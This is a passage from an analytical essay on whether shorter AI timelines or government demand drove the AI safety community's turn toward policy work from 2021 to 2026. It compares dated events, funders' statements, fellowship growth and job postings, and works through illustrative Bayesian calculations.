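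The table lists the main events in order. The number of posts is a minimum where officials reported it as "over" or "more than" a figure, and a dash marks an event that created no posts directly.

| Date | Event | Measure of demand | Number of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | NSCAI's final report | Officials say they lack expertise | – |
| Summer 2022 | First Horizon fellows start work | Offices accept free fellows | 3 AI fellows in government |
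| August 2022 | CHIPS and Science Act | Power to fund AI scholarships, still unused in April 2024 | – |
| October 2022 | Chip export controls | New work for existing agencies | – |
| June 2023 | Hogarth takes over the British taskforce | Government funds posts | 1 frontier researcher at the start |
| September–December 2023 | Senate AI Insight Forums | Senators seek advice | – |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Government funds posts | 172 AI hires by 31 March 2024 |
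| March 2024 | Agencies must name chief AI officers | New duty, sometimes for existing staff | One per agency |
| May 2024 | British institute's fourth progress report | Government funds posts | 30 technical researchers |
| August 2024 | White House update on the talent surge | Government funds posts | 200 AI hires |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Government withdraws its hiring order | – |
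| Early 2026 | NIST describes its staff losses | Government cuts posts | 700 lost, most of them outside AI |
| September 2026 | CAISSI updates its careers page | No vacancies | 0 of 6 teams hiring |
| October 2026 | Britain promises its institute £120 million | Government funds posts | 100 technical staff already employed |
| November 2026 | OPM's update on Tech Force | Government funds posts | About 500 engineers, against a goal of 1,000 |

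## Comparing the dates

Both explanations of the policy turn include claims about the order of events. The table lists the decisions behind the three records alongside the main forecasts and signs of government demand, and measures all their dates from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, a convenient reference point. "By" means that a decision was made no later than the date given.

| Date | Event | Type | Distance from ChatGPT |
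|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy gives transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036 | Forecast | About 6 years before |
| September 2020 | Cotra posts her draft, with a median of about 2050 | Forecast | 26 months before |
| March 2021 | NSCAI's final report on the shortage of AI skills | Demand | 20 months before |
| By 6 August 2021 | Open Philanthropy commits to a policy fellowship | Fellowship | 16 months before |
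| By 25 March 2022 | 80,000 Hours moves policy below technical research | Ranking | 8 months before |
| 2 August 2022 | Cotra moves her median to about 2040 | Forecast | 4 months before |
| By 18 September 2022 | Open Philanthropy commits to a second cohort | Fellowship | 2 months before |
| By 31 December 2022 | Good Ventures pays for Horizon's launch | Fellowship | At most 1 month after |
| Mostly January–June 2023 | Employers approve new policy jobs | Postings | 1–7 months after |
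| June 2023 | Hogarth takes over the British taskforce | Demand | 6–7 months after |
| July 2023 or soon after | AAAS decides on an AI cohort | Fellowship | About 8 months after |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the executive order on AI | Demand | 11 months after |
| January 2024 | AI Impacts publishes researchers' new date of 2047 | Forecast | 14 months after |
| April–August 2024 | 80,000 Hours moves policy back to first place | Ranking | 17–21 months after |

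The decisions in favour of policy work run from August 2021 to August 2024, with one decision in the opposite direction during that period. No single event can have triggered all of them.

### The fellowship came before both causes

Open Philanthropy committed to the fellowship about 12 months before Cotra published her shorter timeline, 16 months before ChatGPT and almost 27 months before Biden's order. The surge in government demand came too late to have caused this decision. Cotra changed her mind gradually, so her colleagues may have heard about part of the change by the summer of 2021, but they didn't mention it in anything they published about the fellowship.

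In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen, the funder's chief executive and president, recall the 2016 estimate of at least 10 per cent by 2036. Cotra's 2020 estimate for the same year was 15 per cent. This older belief could explain why the funder wanted fellows, but the forecast had hardly moved in four years, so it can't explain why the fellowship began in 2021 and not in 2017.

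The shortage of technically skilled policy staff also dates from earlier, which creates a similar but milder problem. Zwetsloot ran into it in 2019, and hundreds of officials had told NSCAI's commissioners about it by early 2021. But the shortage was more recent than the belief, and somebody who had struggled with it was available to run a programme.

The amount of money had changed much more. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reports that Open Philanthropy's grants on global catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of programme staff only doubled, so each employee had roughly three and a half times as much to give away. That would make it attractive to hand a whole programme to an outsider, as Open Philanthropy did with Zwetsloot.

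The funder also had plenty of money but still didn't know which policies to support. Funding a fellowship made sense because trained officials are useful whichever policy turns out to be right. Long-standing concerns and a long-standing shortage, combined with new money, explain the 2021 decision better than a forecast update or a surge in demand.

The 2022 ranking also fits poorly with both explanations. Less than eight months after Open Philanthropy began taking questions about its fellowship, 80,000 Hours announced that it had moved policy down. The timelines forecast on Metaculus were already getting shorter that spring. If shorter timelines were pushing people toward policy, the field's main career adviser had not yet shifted that way and was responding to a demand for engineers.

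### The postings and the ranking came after both

Policy jobs became more common on the 80,000 Hours board in the second half of 2023. That was at least seven months after ChatGPT and eleven after Cotra's update, so either could have caused the rise. But the rise began up to four months before Biden's executive order, so employers can't have been copying the American government's hiring drive. They could have been responding to officials' growing interest, or to Britain, which was already recruiting.

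80,000 Hours promoted governance about a year after that rise, ten months after Biden's order and two years after Cotra updated her forecast. Two years is a long delay for a one-line change to a web page, and the disruption after FTX's collapse explains only some of it.

The ranking came late even as a response to demand. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that there was less political appetite for AI safety in 2024 than in 2023. The Senate's AI forums had led to no meaningful legislation, opponents of regulation had organised, and California's governor vetoed the safety bill that the legislature had passed. 80,000 Hours had announced its new ranking the week that bill passed, and gave governments' readiness to act as one of its reasons. By December, *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argued that the opening created by ChatGPT had been too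 small for the ambitions of the groups that tried to use it.

So the ranking probably followed demand that employers had shown in 2023. It fits the later political mood badly.

### How far an observed order should shift belief

Bayes' rule says how much an observation should change the odds between two explanations:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the observation if demand was the cause ÷ probability of the observation if forecasts were the cause)

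The probabilities in this example are invented. We start with even odds that demand or forecasts drove the turn to policy, and then learn that a decision to expand policy work came after governments had begun asking for help. If demand drove the turn, this order is likely but not certain, because dates are rough and some people act early, so we give it a probability of 80 per cent. If forecasts drove the turn, the decision could have come before or after the first requests, so we give this order 50 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 80/50, or 1.6, which raises the probability that demand was the cause from 50 to 62 per cent.

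The new policy jobs, the AAAS cohort and the August 2024 ranking all fit this description. If these three decisions were independent, we could cube the ratio, which gives about 4.1, or a probability of 80 per cent.

The three decisions were not independent. 80,000 Hours could see the rise in policy jobs on its own board, and AAAS was reacting to the same Congress as everybody else. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the second and third decisions would follow the first, whichever explanation is right, and a 20 per cent chance that all three were independent. The probability of seeing all three in this order is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.742 if demand was the cause, and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5³ = 0.425 if forecasts were. The ratio is 1.75, which makes the probability that demand was the cause 64 per cent, two percentage points more than the first decision alone would give.

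The result depends heavily on the 50 per cent figure. If people who shortened their timelines in 2022 acted within months, most decisions caused by forecasts would have come before governments started asking. If we lower the figure to 20 per cent to reflect this, a single observation gives a ratio of 4 and a probability of 80 per cent. Better dates for the decisions would not settle which figure is right, because that depends on how fast people act on their beliefs.

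The 2021 fellowship came before both supposed causes, the forecast updates and the surge in demand. We therefore need a third possible explanation, which is older concerns combined with new money. Suppose we give the first two explanations a probability of 40 per cent each and the third 20 per cent. If a fellowship that early had a 20 per cent chance under either of the first two and a 60 per cent chance under the third, the third rises to 43 per cent and the others fall to 29 per cent each, leaving the odds between forecasts and demand unchanged.

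### ChatGPT as a common cause

If ChatGPT both shortened timelines and made officials want help, we can learn very little from the order of later events. But ChatGPT seems to have changed how Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, saw the politics more than how it saw the technology. Berger wrote in 2024 that the degree of public interest had surprised Open Philanthropy but the underlying developments had not. It could therefore have changed its plans because of ChatGPT without changing its forecasts much.

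*How did the AI safety talent pipeline come to work so well*, a retrospective on the field's growth, gives a similar account. It describes people building skills and connections from about 2016 to 2021, followed by "talent conversion" from 2022. When AI gained attention and opportunities became clearer, the arguments and a community to act on them already existed. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter on the same donors and organisations, also places the movement's rise from niche to mainstream after generative AI became popular.

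On this view, people had held their beliefs for years, and ChatGPT's release gave them a chance to act on those beliefs. This is closer to the demand explanation, but it still depends on the earlier beliefs, since officials' sudden interest in AI would have attracted few alignment researchers if nobody had been worried about alignment. This view also doesn't account for events before November 2022, including two rounds of the fellowship and Cotra's update.

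### Growth and collapse of funding

FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT came out, so anything that happened in 2023 followed both. Open Philanthropy had expected FTX's Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. The loss of the fund more than halved the money that Open Philanthropy expected to be available for reducing catastrophic risks.

This made Open Philanthropy's own grants look more valuable. By default, it assumes that the benefit of spending grows with the logarithm of total spending, so the benefit of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the total. If the expected total halves, the next dollar does twice as much good. But Open Philanthropy's available assets had also fallen by about half during 2022, before recovering about half of the loss. It paused new commitments on catastrophic risks and lifted the pause early in 2023.

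The pause alone could have produced the rise in policy postings, because organisations that had put off hiring would have received their grants in the spring and advertised in the summer. Two facts count against this as the main cause. Berger says that spending on catastrophic risks didn't increase much in 2023, when the funder mostly expanded its own staff. The pause also covered the whole portfolio, so ending it should have helped technical groups as much as think tanks.

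Open Philanthropy estimated that the number of catastrophic-risk projects worth funding had been rising by around 50 per cent a year because the community was growing, although early signs suggested a slowdown. Three years at that rate would multiply the number by 3.4, so much of the growth in policy work between 2021 and 2024 might have happened without any new forecast or government request. But neither money nor the community's growth explains why policy gained on technical research.

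### Job selection and fellows who create demand

The rise in postings may partly reflect a change in which jobs 80,000 Hours staff looked for, though Clarke's interviews with employers suggest that some of the rise was real.

Reverse causation is a more serious problem, because the funder believes it happened. Berger wrote in 2024 that without the funder's early work, fewer people with AI experience would have been in a position to help, and policymakers would have been slower to act. He said that grantees had contributed to Britain's AI safety summit and Biden's executive order. In a Semafor interview (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*), he argued that philanthropy can pay for technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the same people.

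If this is right, a belief about AI from 2016 could have led to a fellowship in 2021. The fellows and other grantees could then have encouraged an executive order in 2023, which could have helped persuade 80,000 Hours to promote governance in 2024. Someone who looked only at the last two dates would credit government demand for the turn to policy and miss the earlier belief.

The fellows could have helped create the demand for AI staff, since the first of them had been at work for more than a year when Biden signed the order. But only three of them were working on AI in government, while a hiring drive brought in 172 people in five months. NSCAI had called for more technical staff before the fellowship existed, and Britain built its taskforce without any fellows from this Washington programme. The funder has an interest in claiming influence, and its critics in exaggerating it. Fellows probably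 strengthened demand in particular offices, such as the Senate committee that gave one of them a permanent job, but they can't have created most of the national demand.

### What the funders and founders said

People usually explain such decisions in public, often when they have something to defend. Zwetsloot gave his account to The Chronicle of Philanthropy in November 2023, weeks after Politico had described his fellows as part of a billionaire's network. He had good reason to emphasise employers' needs over a donor's beliefs. Yet he also said he had entered the field because he expected AI to have a big effect on society, which did not help his case with critics. Both the employers' needs and the expectation about AI predated 2021.

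Muehlhauser's reasons are better evidence in one respect, because he gave them while the change was happening. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), he wrote that "much has changed" since he had found it so hard to name useful policy goals. He did not prioritize rules that would only slow AI down. He thought being able to slow it during the most dangerous period, which he placed in the future, mattered more than slowing it now.

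This weakens the most direct argument for responding to short timelines with policy work, which is that policy buys time. Muehlhauser did want to be able to buy time later, and several of his twelve ideas would have helped with that. But the difference between buying time now and being able to buy it later would have mattered little to someone who thought the dangerous period had already begun.

Berger's 2024 account is the fullest, and it includes both explanations. Open Philanthropy chooses causes by their importance, how much others neglect them, and how far money can help (tractability). On importance, he said rapid progress had led him to expect more transformative outcomes, whereas some of his colleagues had already assumed such breakthroughs were likely. On neglect, he thought AI risk was getting much more attention but still very little money from other philanthropists. On tractability,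 he pointed to new laws, international meetings and government AI safety institutes.

The cause therefore depends partly on whose decision we mean. The grantmakers who had worried about AI for years were mainly responding to new opportunities. The chief executive, who helped recommend how to divide the funder's money, had also changed his mind about the technology. However, he was explaining a decision to favour catastrophic risks over global health, and a changed forecast could justify that decision without being a reason to favour policy over research.

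In his 2025 review, Berger admitted that Open Philanthropy had been too slow to increase its support for technical safety research. This admission deserves more weight than a claim of success, since a funder gains little by inventing a mistake. Suitable senior staff were hard to find, and the results of earlier technical grants had been disappointing. Policy's share of the field may therefore have grown partly because its main funder was holding back on technical research. MIRI's decision to put policy ahead of research also followed years of disappointing technical work. Neither forecasts nor government demand is needed to explain that part of the turn to policy.

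### The test of 2025 and 2026

The two causes moved in opposite directions after January 2025. Trump revoked the order behind the federal hiring drive, and by September 2026 the American testing centre had no vacancies. 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving became more worried that transformative AI would arrive soon. The two causes are easier to separate in 2026 than in 2025, when many individual forecasters pushed back their dates for transformative AI. Only one kind of government demand fell, however, since Tech Force was hiring engineers by 2026 and Britain's institute kept its budget.

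| Record | If forecasts drive policy work | If government demand drives it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Policy keeps or extends its lead | Technical research catches up or overtakes | Policy stayed first in 2025; the 2026 list has no overall ranking |
| Fellowships | Horizon grows more than programmes with other kinds of donor | Fewer hosts, and smaller cohorts everywhere | Horizon added programmes; TechCongress went from 14 fellows to 15 |
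| Postings | More policy jobs, mainly outside government | Fewer policy jobs, above all in the American government | AI postings rose slowly; no yearly count of policy jobs exists |

Policy still led the September 2025 ranking, but this is weak evidence against the demand explanation. 80,000 Hours had taken about a year to respond to the rise in policy jobs, so it might not have responded to the fall in demand yet.

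The 2026 advice is more informative. 80,000 Hours now calls American electoral politics a key bottleneck. Helping to choose who holds office makes most sense for people who are not satisfied with what current officials want. In its guide to government work, 80,000 Hours warns that job security is low and that many posts are open only to supporters of one party. It generally advises against starting with a junior civil service job, because reaching a senior one takes so long, and recommends fellowships as one of the best ways into government.

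Expecting advanced AI soon would lead to this preference for quick routes over slow ones. In 2023, 80,000 Hours told newcomers to build skills for opportunities that might arrive over decades. But the guide to government work gives no date for advanced AI, and an unstable federal workforce is also a good reason not to plan on spending 20 years working up the ranks.

The fellowships fit the forecast explanation better. The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in *Program Director (Talent)*, a job advertisement with a February 2026 deadline, that it was expanding quickly. For 2026 it planned one or two rounds of its fellowship, at least three rounds of career workshops, two rounds of a Career Accelerator and a second round of a new leadership network. TechCongress, whose larger donors were not funding AI work in particular, barely grew.

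But most of Horizon's additions don't depend on government hosts. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) describes one intended participant as a mid-career professional who needs money and contacts for a transition of 3 to 12 months. Horizon can enlarge a programme like that even if no agency wants another specialist. It also had almost $20 million in the bank at the end of 2024, which would let it expand regardless of what its donors thought about timelines. The advertisement also mentions a steady flow of requests from hiring managers, so some demand remained.

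Job postings are the least useful of the three records here, because forecasts now affect which jobs 80,000 Hours selects. Applicants provide a little more evidence, since 80,000 Hours reported that its job board sent employers more weak candidates in 2025 than in 2024. This could mean that interest in the work was growing faster than the number of suitable people, or just that each person was applying for more jobs.

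Grants are a further test of the forecast explanation, and they count against a simple version of it. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Berger wrote there that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that work put commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected more than $1 billion in 2026. If the technical grants are part of those totals, their share rose from 27 to 45 per cent.

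Coefficient Giving named shorter timelines as its first reason for urgency and an expected wave of new philanthropy as its second. When its timelines shortened and Washington's interest in safety declined, it spent more overall and gave a larger share to technical research. This suggests that forecasts affected how much it spent and the available opportunities affected where the money went.

Better AI models had also made technical research easier, so Coefficient Giving might have shifted money toward it even if policymakers in Washington had stayed interested. The funder still expected its giving to AI governance to keep growing in 2026, and it hired a new head for its AI policy work in Washington.

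Lifland and colleagues published the sharpest forecast update on 10 November 2026, too late for this test because applications for Horizon's 2027 cohort had closed more than two months earlier. On Horizon's usual timetable, the first fellows it could recruit in response would start work in the summer of 2028.
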